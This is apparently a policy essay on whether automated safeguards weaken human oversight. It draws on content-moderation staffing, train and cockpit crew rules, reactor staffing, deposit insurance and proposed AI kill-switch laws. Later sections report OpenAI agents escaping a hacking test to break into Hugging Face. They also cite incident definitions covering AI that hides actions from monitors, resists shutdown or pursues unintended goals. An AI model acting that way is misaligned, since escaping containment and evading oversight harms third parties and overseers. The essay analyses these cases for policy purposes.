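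TikTok's detection rate, 93.8 percent, is exactly the same as the share of violating content it removes without human review. This suggests that TikTok measured its filter only against violations that the filter or a person had found. If the filter removes 94 posts and reviewers find 6 more, the detection rate is 94 percent. If the company then halves its reviewing team and the remaining reviewers find only 3, the rate rises to about 97 percent even though the filter has not changed, because fewer people are looking for violations it missed.

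Appeals can reveal errors without reviewers having to search for them. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30 percent of the 165 million decisions that users challenged through their internal complaints systems. That amounts to tens of millions of errors that platforms corrected after users complained. The 30 percent rate can't be applied to all decisions, because users mostly challenge the ones they think are mistaken.

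TikTok received about 2.5 million complaints a month in the EU in the second half of 2025, around three times as many per user as Facebook or Instagram. But TikTok also makes moderation decisions much more often. It received about 5 complaints per 100 decisions, compared with about 4 at Facebook and 15 at Instagram. Its heavier use of automation has therefore not produced an unusual number of complaints per decision.

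The Digital Services Act requires platforms to decide those complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff", and not by automated means alone. In *Lay-off of TikTok’s entire content moderation team in the Netherlands*, a member of the European Parliament asked whether TikTok could meet that duty without dedicated staff who speak the language. If all 3,674 of TikTok's EU moderators had done nothing except answer complaints, they would have had about 14 minutes for each one. TikTok could comply with far fewer hours, because supervision doesn't require a person to read every complaint. But a platform that automates more decisions will generally have more complaints to supervise.

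Meta's figures since its staff cuts are hard to interpret. In the first half of 2026, users' reports of terrorist content on Instagram rose by almost 38 percent and reports of child sexual exploitation by about 22 percent. On Facebook, reports in every major category fell by at least 10 percent. The two platforms share moderators, so a smaller team cannot by itself explain why reports rose on one and fell on the other. Instagram has been gaining users while Facebook has not, which might account for part of the difference.

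### Two moderators for Latvian

Staff cuts pose the greatest risk to people who use smaller languages, because those languages had so few moderators to begin with. TikTok's Danish-speaking team had already shrunk to 15 people by the end of 2024, so three-quarters of its decline came before the stricter language rule. The Danish study estimates that children aged 8 to 17 account for 43 percent of the time people in Denmark spend on TikTok.

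At Meta, the smallest teams shrank fastest. During roughly 2025, the number of Spanish-speaking reviewers fell by 5 percent, from 3,110 to 2,961, and the number of Portuguese speakers by 8 percent. The number of Danish speakers fell from 39 to 25, returning to its 2023 level after an earlier rise. Estonian speakers went from 6 to 3 and Latvian speakers from 4 to 2. The new language rule may account for some of these changes, and percentages mean little for a team of four. But two full-time Latvian speakers can cover less than half the hours in a week, even if their shifts never overlap, and they have to cover both Facebook and Instagram.

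Papaevangelou and Votta point out that filters also tend to be weaker in languages with little online text to train on. So the languages where filters are most likely to fail also have the fewest moderators to catch the mistakes. Outsiders can only partly check how serious this is. Meta published its filters' error rates for all 24 official EU languages, but X published them for only 7, and TikTok reported them by country instead.

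Even in 2023 and 2024, about 16 million X users in the EU had no moderator who worked in their national language, so automation did not create this gap. For them, a filter that works even moderately well in their language would be an improvement. The danger is greater for Danish users of TikTok, who had a team of reviewers and have lost more than half of it.

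## What railways, airlines, reactors and banks did with their human safeguards

TikTok's staffing records go back only to 2023, but railways and airlines have been automating safety work since the 1960s, and their regulators have often had to explain in public why they allowed or refused smaller crews. Reactor designers now want smaller crews too. The evidence on banks is different because economists have compared countries with and without a backstop for depositors.

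### What different kinds of study can establish

The simplest evidence is a staffing record from before and after a change. *Florida East Coast Railway LLC versus Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), a ruling on train crews by the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, reports that the average crew shrank from around five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s. The court credits new technology, but smaller crews also helped railroads compete with lorries. A staffing record can't separate these causes, but it can sometimes rule out others. Positive train control, the automatic braking system at the centre of today's dispute, became fully compulsory only recently, so it can't explain a fall that was over by the 1990s.

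Comparing early and late adopters, as with the Polish and Czech moderators, would work better, but this is seldom possible with safety equipment. When a law makes every railroad install the same system by the same date, there are few late adopters to compare.

Experiments can compare crews of different sizes on the same task. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration examined pilots in three crew configurations. ALPA, the American pilots' union, which opposes smaller crews, says that flight-path performance was better with two pilots than with a reduced or single crew. Such an experiment can show that a smaller crew does worse at a given task, but not whether airlines would cut their crews if they could. It also tests only the emergencies its designers thought of.

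Case studies of accidents can reveal emergencies that nobody anticipated. But they don't show how often such emergencies happen, and investigators rarely write up the days when a second person wasn't needed.

All of these methods work poorly when disasters are rare. Suppose trains with two-person crews have one disaster in every ten million trips, and trains with one-person crews have two. After a million trips, the one-person crews would have an 82 percent chance of a clean record, compared with 90 percent for the two-person crews. A million trips without a disaster would therefore be almost no evidence about whether one-person crews are as safe.

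### Sagan's warning about adding safeguards

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials rushed to put more guards around nuclear plants. Sagan (2004), a political scientist at Stanford, pointed out in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that leaders need to be seen to act after a disaster, and hiring guards is the obvious thing to do. He warned that more guards could leave the plants less secure, for three reasons.

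First, safeguards can fail together. Suppose an aircraft can fly on one engine, and that on a long journey each engine has a 1 percent chance of simply stopping and a 0.1 percent chance of exploding and destroying the aircraft. With one engine, the chance of disaster is 1.1 percent. A second engine cuts it to 0.21 percent, but a third raises it to 0.3 percent, because two engines were already very unlikely to stop on the same journey and the third adds another chance of an explosion. At a nuclear plant, a guard who secretly works for the attackers is the equivalent of an exploding engine. If each guard has a 1 percent chance of being a traitor, a force of 20 has an 18 percent chance of containing at least one.

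People can also rely on each other. A guard who hears a noise may assume a colleague will check it, or decide it is harmless because nobody else looks worried. Sagan called this social shirking.

The third mechanism, overcompensation, is a form of risk compensation in which an organisation takes more risks because it feels better protected. For example, managers who trust their larger guard force might leave dangerous material in a building they would otherwise have emptied.

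All three problems can occur when the new safeguard is a machine. The software company could have a faulty update, reviewers who skim, and programmers who take more risks. But only the people can shirk, because a filter works the same whether or not people are also checking. Sagan's argument about guards therefore probably overstates shirking in a team of people and machines.

In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) objected that nobody had data on how strong these effects are, and showed how much the answer depends on the assumptions. In Sagan's example of shirking, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead lowered it by 15 percent of its current level for each added guard, and then tried 5 percent of the current level. The table gives the chance that at least one guard does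 the job.

| Guards | Each loses 15 points | Each loses 15 percent | Each loses 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The collapse at six guards comes entirely from subtracting a fixed number of points. Bunn finds the percentage versions more plausible because so many facilities employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently don't think guards become useless in groups of six. This is evidence only of what managers believe, which Sagan argued was wrong, but total collapse is still hard to believe.

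Bunn also gave reasons why a larger force might make each guard more effective. Guards at some American plants told interviewers that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and a bigger force might persuade them to stay. One traitor could be fatal to a force of five guards facing three attackers, but probably not to a force of twenty. However, Bunn also added harms that Sagan had missed. Plants that hire in a hurry may overwork their guards, check their backgrounds less carefully and hold down their pay. Mock attacks with laser weapons could help determine how large a force should be, although the guards know when a test is under way.

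*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) describes other critics who went further. Yellman thought Sagan had exaggerated the dangers of redundancy. Apostolakis doubted that extra guards count as redundancy, because one guard can't necessarily do the whole job alone. This objection matters a great deal for automated backstops, which often do only part of the job of the people they replace.

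Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's ideas in a simulation where officials hire guards whenever security seems too low. Security rises at first, then falls before it reaches the target because some of the recruits are infiltrators. Shirking wastes money and makes the infiltration worse. Overcompensation does no damage by itself but makes the system more vulnerable to a common-mode failure. The fall in security depends on the assumption that the capacity to vet and control guards stays fixed while their number grows. An organisation that expanded both together would avoid much of the problem.

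### Railways: automatic brakes and the second crew member

Positive train control automatically stops a train to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering track where people are working, and trains passing through a switch left in the wrong position. It does only part of a conductor's job. The engineer drives the train, while the conductor looks after the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with mechanical trouble. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US safety regulator, counts eight safety functions of a conductor that the system does not perform.

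Most American trains still have two-person crews, though more railroads have started running some trains with only an engineer. In court, the railroads argued that without a federal rule they would have switched to one-person crews, according to the law blog Notice & Comment. Companies seldom say so openly that they want fewer workers, but the railroads had a reason to exaggerate, because a larger planned cut made the rule look more expensive.

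For decades, no federal rule set a minimum crew size. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) proposed one in 2016 but withdrew it in 2019, saying its accident data did not establish that one-person crews were less safe. An appeals court threw out the withdrawal in 2021, and in April 2024 the FRA issued a rule requiring at least two people on most trains. Smaller railroads can still use one person if they notify the FRA and either the train carries no hazardous materials or the railroad was already running it with one person two years before the rule. The largest railroads need the FRA's approval and must show that one person would be "as safe or safer".

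Either way, the locomotive needs an alerter, a device that sounds an alarm when the engineer has done nothing for a while and then brakes the train. The FRA therefore accepts a machine as a partial substitute for a second crew member, mainly for detecting that the engineer has collapsed or fallen asleep.

Six railroads and two trade groups challenged the rule. The Eleventh Circuit upheld it 2–1 on August 11, 2026, so it remains in force. BLET, a union of locomotive engineers and other train staff, praised the Trump administration for defending a rule that the Biden administration had written.

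The safety record offers some support to both sides of the debate over crew size. In July 2013, a runaway oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and killed 47 people. The engineer had parked it for the night and left without setting enough hand brakes to hold it. Positive train control could hardly have helped, because the locomotive was off and the air brakes had lost their pressure. A second crew member might have set more hand brakes, but might also have left for the night without doing so. Critics of the two-person crew rule reply that one-person crews have been operating safely and that no substantial data support a two-person minimum, as the National Taxpayers Union argues in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1*.

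The FRA also pointed to a rise of more than 40 percent in the rate of accidents caused by human error between 2013 and 2022. Most trains had two people aboard throughout, so the rise is weak evidence about crew size, as the dissenting judge argued. More than 98.5 percent of some 13,500 public comments supported the rule. The FRA had better evidence from people who had worked on trains. One former engineer described a small child on the track who ignored the horn and bell until the conductor ran out onto the nose of the engine to give a warning. Such stories show that a second person sometimes saves a life, but not how often, and many of the people telling them had jobs at stake.

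Some freight trains are now nearly three miles long. The rule also allows railroads to join two trains into one, which halves the crew for the same freight.

### Airlines: from three people to two, and perhaps to one

In the late 1960s, the first Boeing 737s flew with a captain, a copilot and a flight engineer, partly because the pilots' union insisted on it, according to ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard*. The flight engineer monitored the engines, fuel and electrical systems. Automation gradually took over that work, and in August 1980 the FAA certified the new DC-9-80 airliner for a crew of two.

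The union wanted three people in the cockpit and came close to a walkout. To avert it, President Reagan appointed the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement (1981), which also considered the planned Boeing 757 and 767. The task force concluded that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely without a third, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*. Two-person cockpits became standard, and airline flying has since become much safer. Engines, navigation and training improved over the same years, so we can't tell from the record exactly how much the third person contributed to safety. If flight engineers had been preventing many crashes, though, the effect of removing them should have been obvious.

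Manufacturers now want one pilot to fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. Some long flights could then leave with two pilots instead of three or four, according to AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase*. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) funded a study of the idea, *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025). It drew on a large survey of pilots, interviews with industry, earlier research and two simulator experiments, and considered solo flying for up to two and a half hours at a time.

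The most serious problem was noticing when the lone pilot falls ill or falls asleep. In a 1971 study, pilots faked a subtle incapacity, and their colleagues took 90 seconds on average to notice. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could detect the whole range of signs, including sweating and odd remarks, as well as a human can. Pilots would probably reject sensors attached to the body. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but that would often be too late.

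The sleeping pilot is also a poor backup. People can remain impaired for up to 35 minutes after waking. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, and the sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask in that time.

The lone pilot's mistakes are another risk. In one simulated emergency, a pilot flying alone made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport, and the crew corrected it only after the second pilot returned. The simulator studies involved few crews, but in one experiment four in five crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off.

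Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that cruising with one pilot is as safe as flying with two. This is partly because manufacturers had not given details of the equipment that would support the lone pilot. EASA has said that the idea needs more research and new technology, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). FlightGlobal's *EASA expects longer timeline to decision on reduced-crew operations in cockpit* reports that EASA expects no decision on new rules until the end of the decade.

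*Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), a companion study of flights with only one pilot aboard, has the best accident figures. American records for 1980 to 1989 contain 51 cases of a pilot becoming incapacitated on a scheduled airline flight, and each time the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely. The same records contain 32 cases on charter and other on-demand flights, which led to 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot.

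The contrast is large, but it somewhat exaggerates the benefit of a second pilot. The figures come from accident data, so a charter pilot who felt faint but landed safely may never have appeared in them. Charter aircraft of the 1980s also had much less automation than a modern airliner, and some small aircraft can now land themselves. Still, incapacity is fairly common if defined broadly. In a survey for the same project, pilots reported noticing a subtle incapacity in a colleague, which could include severe tiredness, about twice in every 1,000 hours of flying, or once in every fifty ten-hour flights. Pilots who had noticed one may have been more likely to reply, so the true rate could be lower.

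### Reactors: three operators instead of six

In July 1983, four years after the accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set a minimum number of licensed operators for every shift (NRC, *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*). These minimums are a condition of every ordinary operating licence (NRC, *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification*, 2023), so a company that wants a smaller crew has to ask for an exemption.

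NuScale, an American company, designs small reactors that sit in a large pool of water. If the power fails, the water carries away their heat without pumps or human action. This backstop relies on physics instead of software, so a bad update can't disable it, and operators have less to do in an emergency.

NuScale first proposed a crew of six: a shift manager, a control room supervisor, three reactor operators and a shift technical advisor (an engineer who helps diagnose problems). In 2020 it asked the NRC to accept three licensed operators and no advisor. The NRC's staff agreed that the advisor was unnecessary, citing a staffing test, an analysis of the operators' tasks, the control room design, operator training and the plant's "reduced reliance on operator actions". To be exempted from the normal staffing rules, a plant must show that public safety would remain "comparable" to what those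 rules provide.

The evidence for the smaller crew comes largely from a simulator. NuScale tested its original six-person plan by measuring how two trained crews performed in a set of scenarios, and it later ran a second exercise. Small tests like these can show that a crew is unworkable, but they can't rule out occasional failures. If two crews each completed five scenarios perfectly, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent.

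No NuScale plant is running yet, so there is no safety record to compare with the simulations. Power Magazine reports that the NRC has since approved a larger version of the design, after a review that also covered operators' workload. The argument for a small crew is a good one for cooling, because if the reactor cools itself, three more people ready to start the pumps would add nothing. But even if the pool works well, three people have less capacity than six to deal with a fire, a sabotaged control system or a fault that nobody put in the simulator.

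### Banks: what depositors do when someone else will pay

Deposit insurance promises to repay a bank's customers, up to a limit, if the bank fails. It isn't a machine, and it compensates people for a loss instead of preventing one. But it may reduce oversight by depositors, who have a reason to watch their bank when their money is uninsured. If they think the bank is reckless, they can demand more interest or withdraw their money.

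Suppose a bank has a 2 percent chance of failing in the next year, and its depositors would lose half their money if it did. They would want about one extra percentage point of interest to make up for the risk, or about two if the managers doubled the chance of failure. Fully insured depositors would accept the ordinary rate in both cases, so the managers could take the extra risk without paying more for deposits.

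Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Harry Huizinga looked for this pattern across many countries in *Market discipline and deposit insurance* (2004). They found that explicit deposit insurance was associated with lower interest rates on deposits and made those rates less sensitive to bank risk. We would expect this if insurance led depositors to monitor banks less. But countries choose whether to insure deposits, often after a banking crisis, so whatever led to that choice could explain some of the difference.

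In *Deposit Insurance, Moral Hazard and Market Monitoring* (2004), Reint Gropp and Jukka Vesala found, by contrast, that explicit deposit insurance was associated with less risk-taking by banks in the European Union. Their explanation is that before the insurance existed, people expected the government to rescue a failing bank and all its creditors, so nobody had a reason to watch it. Once a law protected only ordinary depositors, the bank's other lenders realized they could lose their money and started watching. These lenders are usually better at it than people with savings accounts.

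Risk fell only at smaller banks that had less valuable businesses to protect and a good deal of subordinated debt, which a bank repays only after its other debts. Large banks showed no such improvement, probably because lenders still expected a government to rescue those banks. Insured deposits also tended to become a larger share of banks' funding, which leaves fewer people with a reason to watch what banks do.

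The two findings are compatible. Demirgüç-Kunt and Huizinga measured how closely depositors watch their banks, while Gropp and Vesala measured how much risk banks take, and depositors can relax while bondholders become more alert. Whether this shift makes banks safer depends on whether bondholders believe they will lose money if their bank fails. In March 2023, American authorities protected every depositor at the failed Silicon Valley Bank, including those far above the $250,000 insurance limit, and each such rescue makes the limit less believable.

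### Why the results differed

| | Overseers before and after | Who must approve a cut | What the backstop leaves to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| US freight trains | 5 to 2, and sometimes 1 | Nobody federal for decades, now often the FRA | Parked trains, mechanical faults, people on the track |
| Airliners, third crew member | 3 to 2 | FAA | Little of the flight engineer's job |
| Airliners, solo cruise | 2 to 1 (proposed) | EASA | Noticing illness, catching the other pilot's mistakes |
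| NuScale reactors | 6 to 3 (planned) | NRC | Trouble unrelated to cooling |
| Banks | Depositors watch less, some lenders more | Governments set the coverage | Preventing the failure itself |

The last column explains more than the backstop's reliability does. Automation took over nearly all of the flight engineer's work, and airlines eliminated the position without visible harm. Positive train control may be excellent at preventing collisions between trains, but it doesn't stop a parked train from rolling downhill. Before cutting staff, an organisation could list the last hundred problems its people caught and test how many the automated system would have caught. Even if the system would have caught 90, the case for fewer people would depend on whether the other 10 were trivial or included potential disasters.

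A staffing rule matters because it decides who has to prove that a smaller crew is safe or unsafe. In 2019, the FRA left crew size unregulated because nobody had shown that one person was less safe than two. Under the 2024 rule, the largest railroads have to show that one person is at least as safe. The rate of accidents caused by human error had risen between the two decisions, but there was still little data comparing one-person and two-person crews. When disasters are rare, whoever has to supply the proof will usually lose. Such a rule can also keep people in jobs that are no longer useful. If the pilots' union had won in 1981, airlines might have paid for an idle third crew member for decades.

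Whether people object to a cut in human oversight depends partly on whether they would bear the resulting losses. The railway that ran the Lac-Mégantic train went bankrupt within weeks of the disaster, leaving the town and others to bear most of the harm. Gan and Gan describe an organisation in a similar position, which pays for only 30 percent of the damage from its errors. In European banking, lenders who stood to lose their own money did the monitoring. Pilots and train crews could lose their lives as well as their jobs, so when a union asks for a second person, a regulator can't easily tell whether it is defending safety or employment.

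## Whether emergency shutdown powers weaken the institutions around them

A rule on train crews protects human oversight inside private companies. Legislators also decide how much to spend on the government's own oversight, including inspectors, evaluators who test AI models before release, and officials who grant licences. In 2026, members of the US Congress and the British Parliament proposed letting ministers order companies to switch off dangerous AI systems. If voters and legislators trusted such a power, they might be less willing to fund these other forms of oversight.

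No study has measured how a shutdown power affects public budgets for AI oversight, and proposals for such powers are too new to supply the data. The effect probably depends on what the inspectors do. Suppose a country can expect one dangerous AI deployment a year, each causing $10 billion of damage, and inspectors who check models before release would prevent half of them for $200 million a year. The inspectors would save an average of $5 billion a year. If an automatic switch cuts the damage from each deployment to $100 million, they would save only $50 million a year, which is less than they cost, and the finance ministry would have a good reason to let them go.

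Now suppose the switch works only when an official orders it, and the inspectors watch for trouble after release. Their warnings prevent nothing without a switch, because nobody can act on them, but with one, inspectors who spot half of the dangerous deployments in time save nearly $5 billion. A shutdown power therefore threatens licensing and testing before release more than it threatens the people who detect and judge incidents.

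### How more safety can mean more danger

In 2024, the economist Philip Trammell set out a simple model of risk compensation, using an AI developer as the example. In the model, extra safety work can lead the developer to build a system so much more powerful that the overall danger increases.

People outside the developer first do an amount of safety work, S. The developer then chooses how capable to make its AI, C. The AI either causes an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, or it doesn't. The chance of survival is

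e^(−C/S)

so survival is certain at zero capability and becomes less likely as capability rises, but more slowly if there has been more safety work. The developer gets nothing in a catastrophe. If everyone survives, it gets C + k, where k is how much better it considers life without the AI than a catastrophe. It therefore picks the C that gives the highest value of

e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

A small increase in capability, C, raises the payoff from survival at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/S. The developer adds capability until the two rates are equal, at C = S − k. If S is smaller than k, capability stays at zero.

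Let k be 1. With 2 units of safety work, the developer chooses a capability of 1, and the chance of survival is 61 percent. Doubling the safety work to 4 would raise that to 78 percent if capability stayed the same. But the developer responds by choosing a capability of 3, and the chance of survival falls to 47 percent. Its expected payoff still rises from 1.21 to 1.89, so by its own measure the developer has not miscalculated.

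Trammell compares this to flying. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first ones, hardly anybody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes. But the effect stopped once aeroplanes were safe enough for wide use. Further safety work then made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly. The model represents this as an upper limit on useful capability. The table keeps k at 1 and compares results with and without a limit of 3.

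| Safety work | Capability, no limit | Chance of survival | Capability, limit of 3 | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |
| 16 | 15 | 39% | 3 | 83% |

The result also depends on k. A developer that considers life without AI no better than a catastrophe (k = 0) always ends up with a 37 percent chance of survival, however much safety work others do. Trammell thinks that in practice compensation usually cancels only part of the benefit, because such limits exist and developers take time to respond.

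A backstop does more damage when people trust it too much. Suppose there are 2 units of safety work, but the developer believes there are 4 because of a new shutdown switch that doesn't work. The developer then chooses a capability of 3, and the chance of survival drops to 22 percent. This is a strong reason to test a switch before anyone relies on it.

Trammell distinguishes risk compensation from displacement of the developer's own safety work. Suppose the developer was doing 2 units of safety work and a public institute adds 2 more. If the developer then cancels its own work, the total is still 2 and the chance of survival is still 61 percent. If it keeps its own work and builds a more powerful system, the chance is 47 percent. So in this example, complete displacement does less harm than risk compensation.

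The model does not include a government, but a licence could act as the limit on capability. If a licence held capability at 1 while safety work rose from 2 to 4, the chance of survival would be 78 percent. A shutdown power would do the most harm if legislators came to believe that it made the licence unnecessary.

### Whether developers are holding back

One critic replied to Trammell that the effect occurs only if safety concerns are already holding developers back a great deal. The critic saw little such restraint among AI developers and thought there might never be much, in which case safety work simply helps. Trammell mostly agreed about the present but expected more restraint once AI could offer enormous benefits along with large risks.

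The critic also pointed out that much safety work, not only testing, helps developers agree on how large the risks are. Without that agreement, the developer who worries least may press ahead while the others wait. This is a good argument for keeping public evaluators even where a shutdown switch exists, because switching off one system doesn't show how dangerous the next one will be.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models, meaning its most capable ones, until its misuse filters improve. The filters are automated backstops, and how soon they improve determines how soon the public gets a more powerful model.

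That is the link between safety and capability Trammell's model needs, but it doesn't show that better filters will make the world less safe. If Anthropic waits until the filters bring the risk down to a fixed level, the public gets more powerful models at about the same risk. The risk would rise if the company overrated its filters, or if the new models could do harm the filters were not built to catch. Anthropic decides when the filters are good enough. A government with its own evaluators could check that decision before release, while one that relied on a shutdown power might learn of a mistake only afterwards.

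### Incidents that never happen

Another argument, from a writer on AI safety in 2026, is that work to prevent visible failures may leave total spending on safety not much higher than it would have been anyway. Such failures alarm companies, voters and governments, who then spend more on safety. Without the failures, they would have less reason to do so.

Suppose a government hires AI inspectors only after serious incidents, 20 each time, and a tenth of its inspectors leave each year. With one incident every two years, the number of inspectors settles at about 100. If better filters cut that to one incident every four years, it settles at about 50. That might be enough if the remaining incidents are no worse than before. But if the filters stop only the simpler failures, half as many inspectors have to deal with the harder ones that remain.

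The argument depends on three assumptions: that incidents lead to more spending, that outside funders can't afford to make up the difference, and that AI systems can't yet take over, so people can recover from whatever goes wrong. The writer accepts that strong controls become very important once the last assumption fails, and doesn't know when it will. The argument also leaves out safety work that has little effect on near-term incidents, such as research on how to verify an AI treaty.

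Some events fit the idea that incidents prompt demands for safeguards. Weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Meta and other companies asked the federal government to help build tools to "deliberately pace" AI development, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece on Congressman Ted Lieu's website. But British MPs had proposed a shutdown power by early June, before the break-in. Worry about AI also doesn't necessarily lead to more inspectors. Lieu cited the break-in as a reason to require a kill switch, so an incident could lead a legislature to require another backstop instead.

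Incidents do harm, which is an obvious objection to relying on them to keep people alert. Hugging Face did not agree to be harmed so that others could learn from it, and nobody can ensure that the next incident will be alarming enough to make a legislature act but small enough to recover from. A less harmful way to keep people alert would be to publicise the failures that backstops catch in time. If a company has to disclose that its filter blocked fifty attempted break-ins in a year, the public can worry about them even though none succeeded.

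The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill in Congress, would partly do this by requiring developers of the most advanced models to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents within seven days. For the most serious incidents, the department would then have 48 hours to notify Congress. How much the bill helps depends on whether an attack that a filter blocked counts as an incident.

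### What the American bill leaves to people

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls, under a law meant for something else, to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would create a power designed for cutting off access to AI models. Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9917.

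The text that Lieu posted, a draft from ten days earlier, covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them. Such companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model's output, cut off its users and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day. Companies could ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to comply in the meantime.

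The draft includes no money or staff for the department, but this is weak evidence of neglect because Congress usually sets agency budgets in separate laws. The lack of required drills is more worrying. The only audit the draft requires takes place after a company says it has obeyed an order. The department could investigate sooner but would not have to, so the first full test of a switch could be a real emergency.

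The decision to act would depend heavily on human judgement. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, decide whether an incident had occurred, and choose a proportionate response. Incidents include unintended behaviour by an AI system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage. They also include an AI system hiding its actions from a monitor, resisting a shutdown, or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend.

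Officials could easily disagree about whether a case qualifies, because the definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face break-in began in a hacking test, so OpenAI could have argued that the exception applied. The department could have answered that the agents had left the controlled environment that the draft's definition of red-teaming requires. Somebody with technical and legal knowledge would have had to settle the dispute within hours.

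The department might not hear of an incident in time. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, whereas OpenAI's agents took a little over 30 hours to get from their test environment into Hugging Face. Since OpenAI can now halt a research job in seconds, the slow steps would be learning of the incident and deciding whether to intervene. The bill therefore makes people who can do this more valuable, but it doesn't provide them.

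### Drills for data centres, but not for ministers

The British proposal focuses more on practice. Labour MP Alex Sobel and ControlAI, the campaign group behind *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, drafted it as an addition to a cyber-security bill. Under *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), a minister could order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system running in one. The minister would need "reasonable grounds to believe" that AI had helped cause a security or operational failure that posed a catastrophic risk, and would have to report to Parliament within seven days.

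Data centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment, set up secure channels for receiving orders, and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report what went wrong and take steps to prevent a repeat before restarting. The government would have to report to Parliament every six months on what might cause such an emergency, which would require at least a few officials who understood the subject.

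The exercises would test whether an operator can receive an order and carry it out safely. A data centre could pass them all even if the minister's advisers could not tell a real emergency from a false alarm. Missing a real emergency would be harmful, and so would an unnecessary shutdown, because a data centre may also run services that hospitals and banks depend on. An exercise could test officials' judgement about when to use the power by giving them incomplete and conflicting reports, sometimes when there is no real emergency.

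Sobel's clause provides no funding for those advisers either. In June, MPs debated it alongside a separate clause that would have required the government to examine whether regulators have adequate resources, as Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records.

The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords and called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. He also wanted a single cyber-security regulator. Before it could start work, ministers would have to tell Parliament how they would staff it and retain experts on each industry, according to the *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). Another of his amendments refers to a proposed clause on inspection and enforcement powers for the AI Security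 Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models.

Other peers addressed funding directly. One amendment in the *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) would stop most of the law from taking effect until ministers had published a plan for funding the regulators, with figures for the first three years. Another would have a professional body check how far regulated organisations employ certified cyber-security staff. Repeating those checks every year would show whether organisations cut these staff after buying better automatic protection.

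### Beside wider oversight or in place of it

In both countries, people who wanted a shutdown power also wanted other forms of oversight. Moran co-sponsored the kill switch proposal and also introduced the incident-reporting bill. Two other members of the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers of the most advanced models to assess and manage their risks and would set national standards for audits. None of the sponsors seems to have argued that a switch would make inspectors unnecessary.

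But legislators can pass one proposal and drop the others. Roll Call reported that Congress had not agreed on a federal framework for AI as of July. A kill switch is the easiest part to agree on, since companies would pay for most of the equipment, while the government would have to pay inspectors every year. The switch is also popular. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), the announcement from Lieu's office, cites a poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring one. The poll doesn't show whether those voters would then want to spend less on inspectors.

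The bill's supporters don't agree on what should follow. In the same announcement, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network predicts that developers who can shut down their agents will "ship faster" and "deploy into higher-stakes markets". He is presenting risk compensation as a benefit, and it may well be one if the switch works and the new uses are valuable. Connor Leahy of ControlAI calls the bill a great step but wants more work on the risk of human extinction. If Congress passed the bill and did nothing more, it would get the faster deployment Beall predicts without the further work Leahy wants.

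A credible threat of shutdown could also lead companies to pay for more staff who could prevent such an order, because switching off a leading model would cost its developer a great deal of revenue. Deposit insurance in Europe seems to have had a similar effect on the lenders it did not protect. The threat works only if companies believe the government would notice an incident and dare to act, which again requires capable officials.

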